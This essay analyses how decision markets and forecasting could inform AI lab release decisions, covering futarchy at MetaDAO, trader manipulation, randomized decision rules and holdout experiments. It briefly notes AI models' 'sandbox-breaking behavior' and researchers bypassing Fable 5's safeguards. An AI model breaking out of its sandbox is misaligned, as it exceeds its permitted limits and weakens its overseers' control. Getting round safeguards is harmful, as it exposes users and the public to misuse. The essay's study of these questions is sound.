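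The system is still small. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight organizations that used futarchy at the end of 2025, up from two a quarter earlier. Their tokens were worth $219 million in total. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* notes that some well-known projects on MetaDAO also use a platform with ordinary voting. One of MetaDAO's founders told Blockworks that people found futarchy harder to learn than expected.

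In October 2025, in one of MetaDAO's larger decisions, traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new META tokens to two venture capital firms. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports trading of more than 878,800 USDC. The firms would have paid about 30% to 40% less than the market price for tokens worth roughly $9 million to $10 million. META rose by more than 16% when the decision came, although a successful fundraising by another project on the platform also helped. Rejecting the plan seems sensible from the holders' point of view, but it didn't require much foresight, because most of the cost to them followed from the discount.

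A more disputed case is Ranger Finance, a trading platform that raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. On March 3, some token holders proposed closing its treasury and returning the money. They alleged that the team had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract investors. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million left the treasury and trading pool, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*. Supporters saw this as protection for investors when a team fails to deliver. Critics thought impatient traders had given a young company too little time.

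Ranger shut down about two months later, and some employees and suppliers never received all the money they were owed. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that one of Ranger's founders partly blamed the liquidation. But the company was already short of cash, and it was also hurt by a hack of a platform it relied on. We can't observe what would have happened if Ranger had kept its treasury, so the shutdown doesn't show whether the traders were right. The markets also measured only the token's value, not the losses to employees and suppliers.

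MetaDAO's record is good evidence that conditional markets can operate, attract money and be used to make binding decisions. It can't show how accurately they estimate effects, because no one observes what would have happened under the rejected options.

### Thin trading and manipulation

The price in a market with few traders may reflect little of what anyone knows. An earlier version of MetaDAO's system matched buyers with sellers, and it had too little trading. The version that Reith and Slusallek reviewed uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. According to MetaDAO's *Meeting with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggested paying people who make proposals and people who provide money for trading. If a token costs $10 in the pass market and $8 in the fail market, and there are a million tokens, the proposal appears to add $2 million in value.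 MetaDAO could pay 5% of that to the proposer and 10% to the people who provided money for trading.

Cancelled bets make thin trading worse. Suppose a lab opens its markets a year before a decision, and a trader thinks that a contract on one option, selling for 50 cents, is worth 60. She would expect a 20% profit if the bet went ahead. But if the lab has only a 10% chance of choosing that option, her expected profit is 2%, and a savings account might pay 4%. Prices will therefore tend to be least reliable for the options the lab is least likely to choose, including any unusual plan it wanted to learn about. A shorter trading period would help.

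Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. MetaDAO's founders like to cite Ben Hawkins's proposal to buy $50,000 of META below the market price. Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to push the markets in favor of the proposal and still failed, according to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. His failure is encouraging, but somebody with more to gain could spend more.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* works through an example of profitable manipulation. A proposer asks a DAO for $1 million to do useless consulting. The DAO's token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the proposal needs a pass price of $1.02 to be approved. The proposer holds the price there by buying every pass-token offered, overpaying by 4 cents per token. Other traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to make this unprofitable. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer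 spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. Manipulating the fail market can be even cheaper because, as a commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* points out, the bets used to push down the fail price are cancelled if the proposal passes.

The analysis also applies the trick coin example to a business decision. A DAO considers spending $600,000 on an advertising campaign that has a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so on average it would lose $280,000. But if traders may learn about the partnership during trading, the campaign is more likely to pass when the news is good, and traders bid up the pass price in anticipation. A proposer can exploit this by submitting the plan while the most important detail is still uncertain.

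One reader replied that these attacks may be more of a theoretical problem, because traders who saw a DAO approve one such payment would expect more of them and lower the pass price by far more than the first payment cost. The reader said that a proposal that took 1% or 2% of an organization's value might lower their own valuation of it by 5% to 10%. That would make manipulation more expensive, but only if traders notice what the proposer is doing.

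Threats are harder to deal with because they can work without any manipulation. In another example from the analysis, a company demands $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to harm the DAO if it refuses. The threat lowers the fail price, and the prices correctly show that paying is better than suffering the harm. Similarly, engineers could lower the expected value of a delay by threatening to resign unless their lab released their model. According to the analysis, somebody has to reject such proposals before trading starts, and whoever has this power could also abuse it.

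## Decision markets that sometimes choose at random

Someone who wants a particular decision has a motive to manipulate a decision market, but even a trader who doesn't care what the lab decides can gain by misleading it, because the lab pays her only for forecasts about the option it chooses. In a 2010 paper, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every trader a reason to be honest.

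### How a false price can pay

Suppose a lab has two launch plans, A and B, and wants the one more likely to get through a year without a serious incident. It opens a market on each and will adopt the plan with the higher price. The price is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. One trader knows that A's true chance is only 0.50, while B's price is correct.

The lab pays traders for improving a price, measured by the Brier score. If the true chance is q, a trader who moves a price can expect to earn

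(old price − q)² − (new price − q)².

If she tells the truth, the price of A falls to 0.50 and the lab adopts B. The lab then cancels the market on A, so she earns nothing for her correction, and she can't earn anything on B because its price was already right. If she lowers A only to 0.71, the lab adopts A, and she expects to earn 0.09 − 0.0441 = 0.0459 points, or about $46 at $1,000 per point. The lab then faces a 50% chance of a serious incident, instead of 30% under B.

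She could earn even more by reporting the truth about A and lying about B.

| Price she sets for A | Price she sets for B | Plan the lab adopts | Her expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0.70 (true) | B | 0 |
| 0.71 (false) | 0.70 (true) | A | 0.0459 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.49 (false) | A | 0.09 |

The false price for B costs her nothing if the lab cancels that market. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this kind of manipulation costless after the fact. She still takes a risk when she trades, because if another trader corrects the price for B before the market closes, the lab will adopt B and she can expect to lose 0.0441.

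*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example. In it, a trader falsely claims that wind energy is certain to lose money so that a company will invest in solar and pay her for correcting solar's price.

Adding more traders who are well informed wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Once the price of A is 0.71, another trader who knows the truth could earn about 0.004 by lowering it to 0.701. But anyone who lowered it below 0.70 would make the lab adopt B, and would earn nothing.

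### Giving every option a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues showed how to give traders an incentive to forecast honestly. When the market closes, the decision-maker uses the prices to give each option a probability above zero, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The market pays traders for their forecasts about the chosen option, dividing each gain or loss by the probability that option had. If plan A had a 5% chance and is chosen, the lab multiplies all gains and losses on A by 20.

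The proof takes two lines. Let d be the probability of an option and S the score a trader expects for her forecast about it under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Then, summing over all the options,

expected pay = Σ d × (S / d) = Σ S.

The probabilities cancel out, so she can't gain by changing them, and each S is highest when she reports what she believes.

Suppose the lab gives the plan with the higher price a 95% chance of being chosen and the other plan 5%. The honest trader in the example now expects to earn 5% × 20 × 0.09 = 0.09. She would expect to earn 0.0459 from either of the false reports in the table.

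Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. They have a reason to work equally hard on every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

The same method removes the selection effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the lab delayed 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose it knew which models were dangerous and chose at random whether to delay each one, using those probabilities. The 48 incidents among delayed dangerous models, divided by 0.8, count as 60. The 1.4 incidents among delayed safe models, divided by 0.1, count as 14. The total is 74 per 1,000, or 7.4%, which is the causal figure for delay. If the lab paid traders this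 way, their best forecast would be 7.4% instead of the conditional figure of 15.9%.

A lab could use confidential test results to set the probabilities of release and delay, provided it actually chose at random with those probabilities and used them to calculate the payments. Chen and colleagues point out that traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. But traders could work out from their payments afterwards what the lab had concluded. A trader whose pay for a forecast about delay was multiplied by 10 instead of 1.25 would know that the lab had considered the model safe.

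The method fails if any option has no chance of being chosen. Two traders who disagree only about an option that the lab will never choose would expect the same pay from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them do best by reporting her own belief.

Even with random choice, the proof covers only one forecast at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly might mislead other traders and then profit by correcting their mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that such a market should still combine traders' knowledge properly if what they know about one option is unrelated to the others. They leave open what happens when it is related. This is the usual situation for a release, because evidence that a model is dangerous affects the forecasts for both releasing and delaying it.

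### Dynomight's impossibility theorem

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight asks whether a better payment formula could make conditional market prices reflect causal effects without any random choices. The proof considers a market on a single option, in which a trader pays some amount for a contract. The organizers must refund her if the final price is below a fixed threshold, but otherwise the payout can depend in any way on what she paid, the final price and the outcome. Dynomight proves that no such formula will always lead traders to bid what they believe the option is worth.

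For example, suppose two traders both think there is a 50% chance that the price of a launch plan will close below the threshold, and that the plan has a 70% chance of success if the price closes above it. They disagree about the plan's chance of success if the lab tried it despite a low price. One says 10% and the other says 50%, so the first gives the plan a 40% chance of success overall and the second gives it 60%. But they would pay the same for a contract, because they get their money back if the price closes below the threshold.

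The theorem assumes that the lab never tries the plan after a low price. A lab that sometimes chooses at random breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. Dynomight accepts that the flaw can be fixed but warns that every solution has drawbacks.

The theorem is also about whether prices are accurate, and a market with inaccurate prices might still pick the best option. One reader of the essay imagined a market on cancer treatments in which amputating a patient's leg is best only if test results come back a certain way, which has a 1% chance of happening. Traders can bid for amputation at little risk because they will probably get a refund, so its price will be too high. But if amputation seemed likely to be chosen for no good reason, traders would sell. The reader concluded that the argument casts doubt on the prices of unlikely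 options but not, by itself, on the market's choice. This is a fair point about many markets, but the trick coins in the previous section show that the choice can be wrong too.

### What random choice costs

The honest trader has to take a large gamble to earn her average pay of 0.09, which is $90 at $1,000 per point. She has a 95% chance of earning nothing, because the lab adopts plan B. There is a 5% chance that the draw selects A, in which case she is equally likely to gain $7,800 because there is an incident or lose $4,200 because there isn't. The proof assumes that traders care only about their average pay, but many people would refuse to risk $4,200 for an average gain of $90.

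The lab also needs enough money to cover the worst case. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest probability it can afford to give an option:

minimum probability = largest possible payment before scaling / budget.

If traders can earn at most $250 on a plan before scaling, a lab with a budget of $5,000 must give that plan at least a 5% chance of being chosen. Lowering the minimum to 1% would require a budget of $25,000. The lab can give all the remaining probability to the option with the best forecast. Lowering the minimum doesn't change the lab's average payout, because larger payments are also rarer, but the largest possible payout grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

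The other drawback is that the lab must sometimes carry out the plan it expects to be worse. At 5%, this happens in one decision out of twenty, or about once every five years for a lab with four major releases a year. In the example, it raises the average risk of a serious incident by one percentage point, which is 5% of the 20-point difference between the plans.

### Securities and outside interests

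Most traders are more used to buying contracts than to receiving scores, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* shows how contracts can give them the same average pay. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, each winning contract on it pays $20 instead of $1, and traders get no refunds if the lab rejects the option. Suppose such a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening if the lab chooses the option. By her estimate, she has a 3% chance of winning $20, which is worth 60 cents on average, so she expects a profit of 10 cents. With the usual $1 payout and refunds, she would expect a profit of only half a cent.

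Traders pay for their contracts in advance, so the lab doesn't have to collect money from those who lose. But a contract that loses 97% of the time is much like a lottery ticket, so it might attract people who enjoy gambling and put off cautious experts.

None of these payments deals with traders who care about the decision for other reasons. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes compensating her for whatever she loses when the mayor chooses the park.

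For this to work perfectly, the mayor must know exactly how much the forecaster would lose. If the mayor knows it only roughly, Boutilier shows how to limit the forecaster's incentive to lie, but not how to eliminate it. The method could be hard to use with a lab's employees. If an immediate release would add $20,000 to the value of an employee's shares, a forecasting prize of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to keep her honest. The lab would have to pay her about $20,000 whenever it decided to wait, and it would need to know about any other reasons she had for wanting a release. Boutilier's method also assumes that the forecast is about something the decision doesn't affect, such as the weather.

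### Paying one adviser for good results

A lab that doesn't want to choose at random could ask one person for a recommendation and pay her a share of the result. Her interests then match the lab's, so it can always follow her advice. Chen and colleagues show that, with a suitable formula, she will also be honest about the option she recommends. One formula that meets their conditions is

pay = 1 if the outcome is good − her Brier score.

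If she honestly reports the true chance q that her recommended option has a good outcome, her average pay is q − q(1 − q) = q². She expects 0.49 for recommending plan B and 0.25 for plan A, so she recommends B and reports a 70% chance of a good outcome. Adding a fixed fee could keep her total pay from falling below zero.

The Brier score alone doesn't do this, because it treats good and bad outcomes alike and can reward an adviser for steering the lab to the worse plan, as in the example from Boeken and colleagues. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which discusses AI systems as forecasters, explains that a decision-maker can't always identify and take the best option under any rule with this kind of symmetry, which the bonus for a good outcome removes.

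This works for only one adviser. Nobody has found a good way to pay several advisers who may disagree, so the lab gives up the main advantage of a market, which is combining what many people know.

The lab's definition of a good result matters a great deal. An adviser paid a share of next year's revenue would tend to favor an early release, even if it harmed people outside the company or led rivals to cut their safety testing. Penalizing her for serious incidents would help, but a disaster with a 0.1% chance would hardly affect her average pay unless the penalty were enormous.

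### Scoring forecasts against an early signal

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose paying forecasters for predicting an early signal instead of the final outcome. The signal might be the decision-maker's own private evidence about how well an option would do. Since the signal exists whichever option she chooses, the forecasters' pay doesn't depend on her choice, and she can always take the best one.

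In their simulations, a signal about an option is favorable two-thirds of the time if the option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. A forecaster who thinks an option has a probability q of success should therefore give a probability of

1/3 + q/3

that the signal will be favorable. For plan B this is about 57%, and for plan A it is 50%. The lab can reverse the calculation to recover the forecasters' beliefs about the plans. But a 20-point difference between the plans has become a difference of less than 7 points in the forecasts, so small mistakes do more damage. With a signal that was no better than a coin toss, the difference would disappear altogether.

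A decision-maker without a private signal could get one from an adviser who receives a share of the result, or from two people she pays by peer prediction. In both cases, whoever supplies the signal must not collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer also assume that everyone's evidence is independent, given how the option would turn out, so shared errors are as much of a problem here as in reciprocal scoring.

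A lab might score forecasters using the result of an outside safety test that finishes after forecasting closes but before the release date. This could reward them for correctly judging how dangerous the model is, but not for knowing how much a six-month delay would help, because the test examines the model as it is now. To reward that knowledge, the lab would need an early signal about the delay's effect, which is much harder to find.

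### Tests with people

Very few tests of these methods have involved people. The largest appears to be the one in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues. They gave social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The 162 participants made 4,412 trades.

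The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being chosen, or about 12%, so the researchers multiplied the payments on the two they drew by 8.5.

| Studies | Number repeated | Number that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 |
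| Random draw | 2 | 0 |

The prices contained useful information. But the experiment had no comparison group that traded without the random draw, so it can't show that the draw made anyone more honest. It also didn't test causal forecasts, because repeating a study reveals whether its finding holds up but doesn't affect whether it does. The random choices added little work, since the researchers had to repeat only two studies that they might otherwise have skipped.

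*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) cites some other experiments on decision markets but reports that none were known to compare trading contracts with giving scored forecasts, so it isn't clear which of the two people handle better. The proxy method has been tested only in simulations, where it did about as well as an ideal forecaster with everyone's information.

Computer simulations also suggest that manipulation may do less harm than the theory implies. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simple programs learned by trial and error which forecasts earned them the most. When the decision-maker chose at random, the programs quickly learned to be accurate. When the decision-maker always took the option with the best forecast, the programs learned to manipulate the forecasts, but the decisions were still often surprisingly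 good. People might behave differently, particularly if they have only a few decisions to learn from.

### Whether a lab could keep its promise

The remedy depends on the lab following the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who promises to hire the slower of two software developers if the draw selects that developer, and they admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". Once the market has closed, the manager has the forecasts and gains nothing by hiring the slower developer.

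Doubts about the promise can quickly give traders an incentive to lie again. Suppose traders expect the lab to ignore half of the draws that go against the forecasts. In the example with the two launch plans, an honest report should leave plan A with a 5% chance of being chosen, but traders expect only 2.5%. The lab still multiplies the pay by 20, so the honest trader's expected pay falls from 0.09 to 0.045. If she falsely reports 0.71, she can expect about 0.047.

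A lab could make its promise more believable by having an outside organization run the draw in public, or by putting down a large deposit that it would lose if it ignored the result. This might be enough for a choice between two announcement dates, but probably not if the draw required the lab to release a model that forecasters considered dangerous. If a serious incident followed, the lab would have to explain to the victims, and perhaps to a court, that it had known the risk and released the model because of a random draw. The lab would be right to break such a promise, and traders would expect it to.

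Delaying a model at random is easier to defend than releasing one at random, so a lab might want to randomize only toward delay. It would always delay when the forecasts favored delay, and would still delay 5% of the time when they favored release. But traders could still profit from understating the risks of release, which is the most dangerous way to mislead the lab. A trader who knows that release is much riskier than its price implies would earn nothing by revealing this, because the lab would then be certain to delay. She would do better to reveal only part of the bad news, so that the forecasts still favor release.

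Random choice is therefore acceptable only if the lab would be willing to carry out every option in the draw. Each option should already meet the lab's safety requirements and be reversible if something goes wrong. A quiet or a loud announcement might qualify, as might two launch dates a few weeks apart. Publishing a model's weights would not qualify, nor would releasing a model that had failed a safety test. The lab should remove such options before the market opens, but then it can't use the market to learn what effects they would have had.

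## Which release questions a lab could test

A lab can randomize parts of a release without leaving the whole decision to chance. For example, it could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and score forecasts against the difference between the two halves. This works well only when a change affects just the users who get it.

| Where the effect occurs | Examples | What a lab could compare | Could it score a forecast of the effect? |
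|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Misuse, mistakes, relying too much on the model | Up to millions of accounts | Yes |
| An organization or region | Software flaws fixed, fraud against a country's residents | Hundreds of organizations or a few dozen countries | Sometimes |
| The whole world | Rivals' pace, new regulation, a catastrophe | Nothing, since there is only one world | No |

### Staged access and holdout groups

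Labs already release some models in stages. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first allowed only a handful of organizations to use its Mythos model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later.

Staging a release limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it doesn't measure the effect of access, because the early users are not typical. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how security professionals can apply for three tiers of access to models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. People who pass this vetting are probably less likely to attack anyone than the general public. If Anthropic compared the two groups, this additional selection effect might make removing safeguards appear to reduce misuse.

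A *holdout group* avoids the problem. The lab picks some users at random to keep the old version for a while, and everyone else gets the new one. It could also randomize vetted access by holding a lottery among qualified applicants and admitting the winners a few months early. In a *regional rollout*, the lab would introduce the model country by country, in random order.

The number of users a lab needs depends on how rare the outcome is. A standard approximation is

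n = 7.85 × (variance in one group + variance in the other) / gap²,

where n is the number of users in each group and the gap is the difference the lab wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 7.85 reflects two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose 2 in 10,000 accounts misuse a model under its old safeguards, and the lab wants to know whether new safeguards cut this to 1 in 10,000. It would need about 235,000 accounts in each group, and would expect about 47 cases of misuse under the old safeguards and 24 under the new ones. With 20,000 accounts in each group, it would expect four cases and two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

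Common outcomes are much easier to study. If safeguards block something in 5% of sessions and a new version cuts that rate by 55%, about 720 sessions in each group would be enough to detect the drop, provided each session comes from a different user.

The lab must also look for misuse in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a safeguard that both prevents misuse and detects more of it could make its group look worse.

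### When one user's access affects others

A comparison with a holdout group gives the wrong answer if what other users do affects the group's members. Suppose the new safeguards would stop half of the 2 in 10,000 users who misuse the model, and everyone they stop opens one more account. Random assignment puts half of those accounts under the old safeguards, where the misuse succeeds. The lab would count about 2.5 cases per 10,000 users under the old safeguards and 1 under the new ones. It would conclude that the new safeguards prevent 1.5 cases, although giving them to everyone would prevent only 1.

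Sharing can hide an effect instead of exaggerating it. If someone uses a model to write a hacking tool and posts the tool online, people in both groups can use it. Attacks may then rise equally in both, and the comparison would not show the harm.

The usual remedy is to randomize larger units, such as companies or countries, so that most of the people who influence each other are in the same group. But this leaves far fewer units to compare. Suppose misuse rates naturally vary between countries with a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. To detect a drop of 1 in 10,000, the lab would need about 16 countries in each group according to the formula, even with unlimited users in each country. Effects can also cross borders, since a fraudster in one country can target people in another.

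### One launch, one observation

Each launch gives a lab only one observation of how a rival reacts. Suppose immediate release leads to a 50% chance that a rival rushes out a model, and a delay lowers this to 20%. To detect even an effect this large, a lab would need about 36 immediate launches and 36 delayed ones. At four major releases a year, that would take 18 years, and the lab would have to decide at random each time whether to release immediately or delay.

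The AI industry would have changed greatly long before then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. After a six-month delay, the best models could therefore handle tasks about three times as long as at the start. At the same pace, task length has grown about tenfold since a launch a year ago.

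The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

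Forecasts can go out of date almost as quickly as past cases. In January 2026, when the longest task length METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works there, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model. That estimate was very imprecise, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. A lab should ask its forecasters shortly before it decides, and ask them again if the decision slips.

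Even tests on users have to be quick. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so a six-month holdout would have ended after the company replaced the model being tested.

### How much weight a forecast deserves

When a lab can't test an effect, it has to decide how far to trust a forecast of it. Suppose the lab is considering changes that could raise or lower the chance of some bad outcome. The true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while the forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the forecast deserves a weight of

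variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors) = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2.

A predicted reduction of 5 points should therefore count as a reduction of 1 point. Effects as large as 5 points are rare in this example, while errors of 4 points are common, so the prediction is more likely to reflect a small effect and a large error. If both follow bell curves, the lab's remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which leaves a 29% chance that the change does harm.

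Weighting the panel's forecast can reverse a decision. Suppose a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 2 points. The panel's forecast of 5 points seems to justify waiting, but the weighted estimate of 1 point doesn't. At the same weight, the panel would have to predict a reduction of 10 points for the weighted estimate to reach 2.

If similar changes have usually helped, the lab should pull the forecast toward their average effect instead of toward zero. If the average reduction is 2 points, a forecast reduction of 5 points becomes 2 + 0.2 × (5 − 2), or 2.6 points.

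Adding forecasters raises the weight only to the extent that their errors differ. If all forecasters share half of the error variance of 16, the weight cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 8), or one third, however large the panel.

A lab can estimate the weight to give a panel's forecasts from its own experiments. It could have the panel forecast the effects of 30 user tests before they run, then plot the measured effects against the forecasts and fit a straight line. If the measured effect rises by 0.2 points on average for each extra point the panel predicts, the weight is 0.2. Chance errors in the measured effects make this estimate less certain but don't systematically raise or lower it.

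The weight may not apply to other subjects. If the panel's errors about rival labs had a standard deviation of 8 points and the true effects varied no more than those the lab can test, its forecasts should get a weight of only 0.06. But the effects on rivals might vary more, which would raise the weight. The lab can't measure how much the errors or the effects vary for rivals, so it would have to use its judgment to weight those forecasts.

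### Three questions about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model with two kinds of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. The release raises questions at each of the three levels.

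*If Anthropic gave half of new Fable 5.2 accounts, chosen at random, the new safeguards and the other half the previous ones, how would the rate of confirmed cyber misuse within 30 days differ?*

Anthropic could score this forecast. It already has a related figure from early testing, in which Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, because it could reflect either fewer false alarms or more successful attacks. Anthropic would need the 235,000 accounts per group calculated earlier to detect a doubling of misuse from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

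The lab would also need to inspect what users did. Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that some eligible customers can use the model without this retention. Anthropic would have to leave these customers out of the test, so the result might not apply to them.

Forecasters could practice by predicting changes in how many requests the safeguards block, which a lab can measure within days. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In July, it added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, it cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A panel that had forecast each of these changes would now have a short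 track record on questions very similar to the lab's own.

*Among organizations that qualify for Mythos 5.2, how many more serious flaws in their own software would those admitted now fix within 90 days than those that had to wait?*

Anthropic could test this question by running a lottery among qualified applicants. The results would be better evidence than its customers' impressions. A senior engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1. But Mozilla used the two models in separate searches. The comparison may understate the improvement because earlier searches had already removed the easier flaws, or overstate it if Mozilla's methods also improved.

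The lottery would have its own problems. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, every organization that uses the browser becomes safer, including those still waiting for Mythos, so the question has to be limited to flaws in each organization's own software. Pogorelec also notes that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos through a separate security product without joining the verification program. Anthropic would have to exclude those customers or close that route during the test. The lottery would also leave some defenders without a useful tool for three months, which is hard to justify unless Anthropic can't admit everyone at once.

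*Would offering only Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations, without releasing Fable 5.2, make the US government less likely to restrict Anthropic's models by May 9, 2027?*

Nobody can score the answer to this question, because Anthropic released both versions.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The trigger was a weakness in the public version, which suggests that a restricted release might have avoided the controls and the suspension. But the government also restricted Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. A single case can't settle which of these facts matters more,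 and Anthropic has since changed its safeguards and begun working more closely with the government.

### Confidential evidence and paid forecasters

A lab may not want to share the test results that its forecasters need. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab that published the evidence behind a forecast about acceleration risk could therefore add to that risk.

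The agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A lab could give forecasters the same rights. It could also deposit their questions and probabilities with an outside organization on the day they make them, to be published once the information is no longer sensitive. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 exercise included neither disclosures like METR's nor the forecasters' questions and probabilities.

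A panel of forecasters with the access METR had at Anthropic might still disagree about what the test results mean. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

A paid forecaster who hopes for more work also has a reason to please the client if nobody can score the forecast. There appears to be no published study of how much this affects forecasts for AI labs. But outside reviewers have criticized a lab in public. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

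The reviewers in that example criticize an argument that is already written, whereas forecasters supply numbers that a lab can ignore without telling anyone. The lab could reduce the pressure on forecasters by agreeing on the panel, the fee and the right to publish before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise it could hire several panels and report only the one it liked.

### Forecasts that change the decision, and forecasts that don't

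If a lab follows its forecasters' advice, it will mostly be able to score forecasts that favored the options it chose, which makes even an unbiased panel look too optimistic. Suppose two launch plans each carry a 10% risk of an incident, and the forecasts for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the lab always adopts the plan with the lower forecast, it will tend to choose the one whose risk the panel underestimated. The forecasts for the adopted plans will average about 7.7%, but incidents will occur in about 10% of launches. Weighting the forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes would correct for this.

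A forecast may also change nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied this in a project with the US State Department's anti-narcotics bureau. The bureau had helped Colombia destroy coca, the plant used to make cocaine, by spraying it from the air. After Colombia suspended the spraying in May 2015, the bureau had to decide how much to spend on destroying the plants by hand and how much to keep in reserve in case spraying resumed.

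CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) reports that Good Judgment's superforecasters thought Colombia was unlikely to allow spraying again before its president's term ended in August 2018. The bureau already thought so too, so the forecast gave it little reason to change its plans. The official in charge of the programs said that a high probability would probably have led the bureau to spend less on manual work or choose shorter projects. This is one official's account of what he would have done, and CNAS was a partner in the project, so it isn't strong evidence that a surprising forecast would have changed the bureau's plans.

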